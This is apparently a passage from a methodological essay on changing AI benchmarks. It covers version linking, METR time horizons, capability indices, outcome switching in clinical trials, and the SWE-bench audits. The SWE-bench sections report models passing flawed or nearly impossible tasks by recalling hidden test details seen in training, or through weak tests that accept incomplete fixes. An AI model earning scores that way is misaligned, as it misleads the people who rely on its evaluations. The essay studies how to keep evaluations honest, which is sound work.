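Suppose a team trains a system on questions like the old ones until it scores 90 per cent on the old benchmark, although its real ability is 0. It then scores 50 per cent on the new questions, which are no harder. Anyone who uses this system to link the two versions will give it an ability of 2.2 and conclude that the new questions have difficulty 2.2, mistaking the effect of over-optimisation for difficulty. A new system that scores 50 per cent on the new questions without such training will then also get an ability of 2.2, and the whole field will seem to have improved.

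The remedy is to link the versions through systems that nobody optimised for the old one, or at least to check whether the optimised systems give a different link. In the example, an unoptimised old model with ability 0 would score 50 per cent on both suites, which would reveal the mistake. Common items need the same check. If a new system does far better on them than on the new questions, and older systems don't, the common items have probably leaked or become a target.

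A link between tests of different constructs is invalid, whichever systems are used to make it. In the imaginary sycophancy project, the model scored 90 on the factual questions and 40 on the essays. Suppose another model scores 70 and 60. Linking through the first model makes the essays 2.6 units harder than the questions, but linking through the second makes them only 0.4 units harder. The calculation always gives an answer, but here the answer depends on which model the team used, because resisting false claims and giving honest feedback are separate abilities. The team should start a second series for the essays and leave the first unchanged.

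### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that they can complete. The length of a task is the time that a skilled human needs for it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. The formula in METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions (2026) looks much like the one above:

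$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}.$$

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Task length, measured in human time, replaces difficulty. In principle, METR can therefore add new tasks without linking them through shared models, because human time already determines where each task falls on the scale.

In January 2026 METR tested this with a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, increasing the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). It also updated the definition or the human time of 53 others, so only 102 tasks stayed unchanged. Some of the old tasks had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and the old suite had too few long tasks for the newest models. METR reran 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others were too far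 behind the best models to affect the trend.

These are the estimated horizons for some of the models, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

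GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old suite, and about 61 times as long on the new one. Comparing GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one gives a factor of 40, which matches neither suite's result.

METR had changed its testing software at the same time, so it needed an experiment like NAEP's in 1988. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, the software made hardly any difference to the estimates for the three models METR tested. METR concluded that most of the change in the table came from the tasks and from luck in individual runs.

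METR also noted that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those intervals account for the variation expected if every task were redrawn, and much of the old suite was kept. METR explains the differences by saying that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better and accepts a slight change in what it is estimating.

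The estimated doubling time of horizons also fell, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. The two calculations used somewhat different sets of models, so the new tasks may not explain the whole difference. For the full series since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models. If a rerun had lowered their estimates, as it did for GPT-4, the long-term trend would have become steeper.

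METR's estimates changed again in March 2026, without any new runs. Its fitting program had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. METR removed the effect of the penalty on 3 March, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon had been 320 minutes in January. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figure from METR's data file in October, lists it as about 4.9 hours, or 294 minutes. METR could correct the whole series at once because it had kept the result of every run.

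That correction removed a mistake, but several defensible choices matter more for models near the upper limit of the suite. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When it altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The estimate fell even though the results were better, because the original fit had flattened the whole curve to account for a few very easy tasks the model had failed. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15 per cent of the suite, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of tasks on which the model did unusually well. METR suspects that this drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, not that the model had seen them before.

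The times people need to complete the tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the new suite's 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It calculates that four in five such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time.

This uncertainty affects the horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but no variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. However, the reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look too short compared with the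 easy ones, and the growth rate would be wrong as well.

Human time may not be an even scale of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the rapid growth in horizons may come from models passing through this range, and difficulty could level off over a different range in a suite with a different mix of tasks.

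By the spring of 2026 the new suite was also running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR published a further update in November, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also attempted some tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the resulting designs useful. Longer coding tasks can plausibly extend the old scale, but tasks that depend on judgement may measure something else, in which case a model needs a separate score for them.

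### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks have no outside unit like human time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join them through the models that took them. They treat a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a question, and predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program estimates all three together from a large table of scores. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but the program can still make these estimates when much of the table is empty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

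The approach can compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and the first has difficulty 0. Model A scores 50 per cent on the first, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88 per cent on the first, so its capability is 2. B also scores 50 per cent on the second, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model C takes only the second benchmark and scores 88 per cent, so its capability is 4. The approach predicts that C would score 98 per cent on the first.

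C's place on the scale depends entirely on B. If special preparation for the first benchmark raised B's score from 73 to 88 per cent, B's capability is really 1, which makes the second benchmark's difficulty 1 and C's capability 3. In a real table many models connect each pair of benchmarks, so one specially prepared model distorts the scale less. Preparation common to a whole generation of models, like the practice with multiple-choice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, would not average out.

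The index's zero and unit are also arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every α. The publisher therefore has to set the zero and unit by convention. Adding new benchmarks or models also means fitting the table again, which can change the values of old models that nobody has retested. Comparisons between two models should therefore use values from the same edition of the same index.

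At least two AI companies now keep their own versions. OpenAI's internal version showed progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's estimate, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Progress might have sped up, or the difference might come from the starting dates or from the benchmarks and models behind each version. Calculating both versions over the same period, for models that appear in both, would help identify the cause.

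Anthropic's version of the index has mattered more. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

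The choice of unit cancels out in a ratio of two growth rates on one index, but the ratio is meaningful only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. The logistic formula sets the spacing of the points, and researchers can check that spacing against the scores only where models of different strengths take the same benchmarks. If the newest benchmarks stretch the top of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration, much as the flat stretch in METR's tasks makes some tenfold gains easier than others. Such stretching would not change the ranking of the models, but it might change the ratio of 1.9.

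## Who should decide that a benchmark changes, and by what rule?

Researchers can link an old benchmark to a new one whatever the reason for the change, but the reason matters. A team that has already seen its results may not be able to tell whether it is revising the benchmark because it has found a real flaw or because its favourite method is losing.

### One method, five benchmarks

Suppose the imaginary sycophancy team has a new training method that is really no better than the old one. The team tests for improvement at the 5 per cent level, so on any one benchmark the new method has a 5 per cent chance of looking significantly better by luck. On the factual questions it shows no improvement. Somebody points out that users mostly bring essays, so the team tries feedback on essays instead. After that it tries pushback, opinions and long conversations, and it stops as soon as the new method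 wins. If the errors on the five benchmarks are independent, the chance of a false success is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23.$$

With ten benchmarks, the chance of a false success would be 40 per cent. Real benchmarks overlap, which lowers the risk. If the errors on any two have a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks give a false success about 17 per cent of the time. Each switch may have had a good reason, but a reader who sees only the last benchmark will think the risk was 5 per cent.

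The team can avoid this by naming its main benchmark before it has any results. If it wants a win on any of the five to count, it can demand significance at the 1 per cent level on each, which brings the overall risk back to about 5 per cent. But it will then miss more real improvements. An improvement that the ordinary test would detect 80 per cent of the time on a given benchmark would pass the stricter test only 56 per cent of the time. If the team instead averages the five scores with weights chosen in advance, it makes only one comparison and can use the ordinary test.

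### How well do clinical trials keep to their outcomes?

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. Many countries now require them to register a trial's outcomes, the measures by which they will judge the treatment, before the trial starts. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether published trials kept to their registered outcomes. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. It compared each paper with a protocol dated before the trial began or, if none was public, with the registry entry. If a paper declared a change to an outcome, *COMPare* counted that outcome as correctly reported.

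The trials had specified 97 primary outcomes, the ones that matter most. The papers reported 74 of these correctly, presented four as secondary outcomes and left out 19. They also left out 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes, and reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies. The journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published none. Both said they lacked space to report every registered outcome, although the papers included hundreds of unregistered ones. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that had taken the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at the *Annals of Internal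 Medicine* objected that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship" and that a trial's first plan can be wrong. That is true, but Goldacre and colleagues had accepted any declared change. They had also declared the two outcomes they added late to their own study.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies of 20 teams whose trials they had criticised. One team, which had compared drugs for high blood pressure, replied that it had fixed all its outcomes before anyone saw the results. If so, the results can't have influenced its choice of outcomes, but readers could not know this from a paper that didn't mention the change. Goldacre and colleagues also found several conflicting sets of "prespecified" outcomes for that trial.

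The project measured how often authors changed outcomes without saying so, not how often the change made a treatment look better. On the latter, Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of earlier research. Eight studies in the review examined the effect on statistical significance, and they found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in half the trials.

### Which changes do trial rules allow?

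Trial guidance permits many changes, but it is strictest about those made after unblinding, the point at which researchers learn which patients received which treatment. According to ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2024), an international guideline first issued in 1998, redefining the primary outcome after unblinding is almost always unacceptable, because the resulting bias is hard to assess.

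Evans (2007) explains in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation* that the decision to change an outcome should be independent of the trial's own data. If the sycophancy team had switched from factual questions to essays before seeing any scores, the new method would still have had only a 5 per cent chance of a false success. Evans would ask where the new information came from, whether anyone had reviewed interim results, and above all who was making the decision. A result from another trial is a good reason for a change, but a hunch from watching one's own patients is a bad one, even if nobody has run a formal analysis.

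Combined results can also reveal how each group is doing. If 95 per cent of all patients in a two-group trial recover, both groups must be doing well. Evans therefore suggests that an outside committee with no access to the data should advise on changes. Vague definitions also let researchers choose between measures without any official change. "CD4 count", a measure of immune function, could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, or whether the count doubled, and researchers could compute all three and report the best result.

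These rules can delay recognition of a real benefit, as may have happened in the Physicians' Health Study. Its monitoring committee recommended stopping early because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce total deaths, the primary outcome. The data did show fewer heart attacks, but the US Food and Drug Administration would not approve aspirin for preventing them on that evidence, because heart attacks were not the primary outcome.

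Even a change made under a rule written in advance can look suspicious. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* criticises a seven-year heart trial that widened its primary outcome in January 2018, 11 months before its expected end. The 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to do this if the primary outcome was rarer than expected across both groups. But the full protocol didn't appear on the public registry until a month after the change.

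A strict ban on looking at results would be impossible for many AI benchmarks, because people often can't define good criteria until they have seen outputs. Evans describes an alternative for large trials, in which researchers use the first stage to choose the outcome, then test the treatment only on data collected afterwards. The sycophancy team could likewise revise its rubric as often as it liked while reading one batch of answers, then freeze the rubric and compare its methods on new prompts. ICH similarly distinguishes exploratory trials, which researchers may adapt as results come in, from confirmatory trials, which have to provide firm evidence.

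### How much choice do AI researchers have?

Most AI researchers don't register their benchmarks in advance, so they have plenty of freedom to choose. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much that choice could matter. It ranked 55 models by their scores on every possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first. For the top three or top five places, almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed.

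So the developers of any of those six models could have claimed first place by picking the right four tasks. The model may really be better at those four, but that isn't enough evidence to call it the best language model. The other 49 models would not have come first on any set of four, so there is a limit to how much choosing tasks can help a weak model. Dehghani and colleagues thought the danger was greater in fields such as recommender systems and reinforcement learning, where researchers could also choose the data and the test settings.

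Developers still have a lot of choice over which benchmarks they report. Zhu and colleagues found 416 candidate benchmarks in the technical reports of their 117 models, and kept 158 after removing those with scores for fewer than three models and applying other filters. The reports gave AIME 2025 scores for 61 of the models and MMLU-Pro scores for 47. Some gaps have innocent explanations, since a developer has little reason to report a saturated benchmark or one for a skill that its model lacks. The counts don't show how many unfavourable scores developers left out, and finding that out would require a list of what each developer ran.

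*GardenBench* (2026) adds that outside researchers have reported lower scores for some models than the developers had. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two further ways researchers can get a favourable comparison, by choosing weak rivals or by rescoring the rivals themselves and doing it badly. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines, says researchers must not choose a benchmark because they want to show that a new idea is better. That is good advice, but other people can't check a researcher's motive, whereas they can check when the benchmark was chosen.

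### SWE-bench, repaired and retired

SWE-bench, published in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and tests whether its fix works. Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each, and published 500 of them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard test of coding ability. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

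OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests too strict | 49 | The tests require a function name that the bug report never mentions |
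| Tests too broad | 26 | The tests check three fixes, but the report describes one |
| Other | 7 | |

The error rate for the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4 per cent if the problems that o3 could solve are less often faulty. The 82 problems known to be faulty make up 16.4 per cent of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out 362 problems. If all 82 were impossible to solve, no model could honestly score above 83.6 per cent, and the best score was already 80.9 per cent.

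Some models were passing such problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one case it mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the hidden tests required, and placed it in roughly the right version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, so they had evidently seen that material in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of such exposure.

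Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30 per cent. This audit and the earlier one can't be used to tell which benchmark is worse, because they selected tasks in different ways.

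Models can pass some "broken" tasks. A model that scores 80.3 per cent passes about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these passes may have been undeserved. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through, as the main fault. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the solution. The score could therefore be too high or too low, and removing only the tasks that models fail would raise it.

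### Can a developer audit its own test?

OpenAI's models are scored on these tests, and any developer benefits if people agree that the tasks its models fail are faulty. Choosing problems to review based on o3's failures adds a bias even if every reviewer is honest, because the reviewers will find the faults that lower o3's score and miss those that lower only its rivals' scores. A revised benchmark without the 82 problems would therefore tend to favour o3.

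OpenAI did not publish such a revised ranking, and much of what it reported was embarrassing for the company. It criticised a benchmark it had created, found leaks in its own models and retracted its own advice. The audit is therefore less likely to have been self-serving, though a company loses little by retiring a test on which its models have almost stopped improving.

Outside checks exist but are incomplete. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates the benchmark "Flawed", but gives an earlier estimate that only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems have errors, well below OpenAI's minimum of 16.4 per cent. The two organisations may have defined errors differently. OpenAI organised both the agents' and the engineers' reviews of SWE-bench Pro. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects benchmarks more neutrally, by including those cited in the release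 reports of at least two developers.

The same idea could apply to individual tasks. An auditor could draw 100 at random, so that models' failures don't influence which tasks are checked, and give them to engineers who don't know how any model did. If 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, the estimate of that share would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to keep using the benchmark.

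### Rules for changing a benchmark

A research team could adopt any of six rules, which prevent different errors:

| Rule | Error it prevents | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State beforehand what would justify a change | Changing the test because a method is losing | Unexpected flaws still need a decision |
| Keep a dated record of changes | Unannounced changes, and comparisons across versions | Little for the team, more for those who check it |
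| Report old and new scores together | Dropping a benchmark that gave a bad result | Running the old benchmark for longer |
| Rerun every baseline | Mistaking an easier test for a better method | Computing time, and some old models are gone |
| Give the held-out benchmark a separate owner | Adjusting the check to suit the method | Staff, and faults that outsiders can't see |
| Open the final test only once | Choosing a method by its luck on the final test | The team needs a new test next time |

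Of these, rerunning the baselines has the most direct support. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software and limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly although the problems were the same. Anyone who compared a new model's score after the upgrade with an old model's score before it would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for progress. Epoch reran its key models and took the earlier results off its default graph. A rerun is fair only if the team takes as much trouble over the baselines as over its own method, so the team should compare the rerun scores with the baseline developers' published scores.

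Stating the reasons in advance has a sound statistical basis, but the record in medicine shows that people often ignore their own plans. Goldacre and colleagues could catch missing outcomes because the trials were registered, but registration had not stopped authors from leaving them out. Trial statisticians can control the false-positive rate when an outcome changes partway through a trial, as in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (2025), but that method assumes that nothing observed in the trial influenced the decision. In AI, stating reasons in advance is still mostly a proposal. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers publicly register which results would indicate a substantially higher risk than they expect from a model.

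A dated record helps only if somebody reads it. Epoch AI's log gives the version number and date of each change and notes whether Epoch expects scores to move, so a reader can find the break in the series within a minute. In the COMPare sample of trials, by contrast, only 13.7 per cent of new outcomes were declared as new. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current trial-reporting guidance, asks for the reason and timing of every important change, because changes made before unblinding carry a different risk from those made after. A benchmark record should similarly note what the team had seen when it made each change.

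The reason to report old and new scores together is that researchers often drop results when nobody makes them report everything. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to report established measures and allows them to add others. A rule that requires both scores shouldn't keep a broken benchmark in use forever. A team can set a condition for retirement in advance, for example that at least half of the tasks a chosen model can't reliably solve are faulty. SWE-bench Verified would have met this condition for o3, since 82 of the 138 problems that o3 couldn't reliably solve were faulty. Zhu and colleagues would keep saturated benchmarks as basic sanity checks.

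No study seems to have compared teams that have a separate owner for the held-out benchmark with teams that don't. A separate owner who doesn't know which method would gain from a change can't favour it, which is also the argument for Evans's outside committee. In a small project, the owner could be a colleague from another team. The researchers would describe a suspected fault without mentioning scores, and the colleague would decide whether to repair the task. The cost is hard to estimate. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of benchmarks for robots and similar systems, compares the costs of checking, version control and rotating hidden tests only in general terms, because most papers don't report budgets or working hours.

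A final test that is opened only once needs fewer held-out cases. The standard bound requires about 740 for a single method, compared with about 1,740 for 150 methods fixed in advance. But an unopened test may be full of unnoticed faults, as the first users of SWE-bench Pro could have found, so the owner should first try it on models that aren't part of the comparison. If a fault is still found after the team has seen its result, the owner can fix it for every method at once, and the team can publish the original score next to the corrected one.
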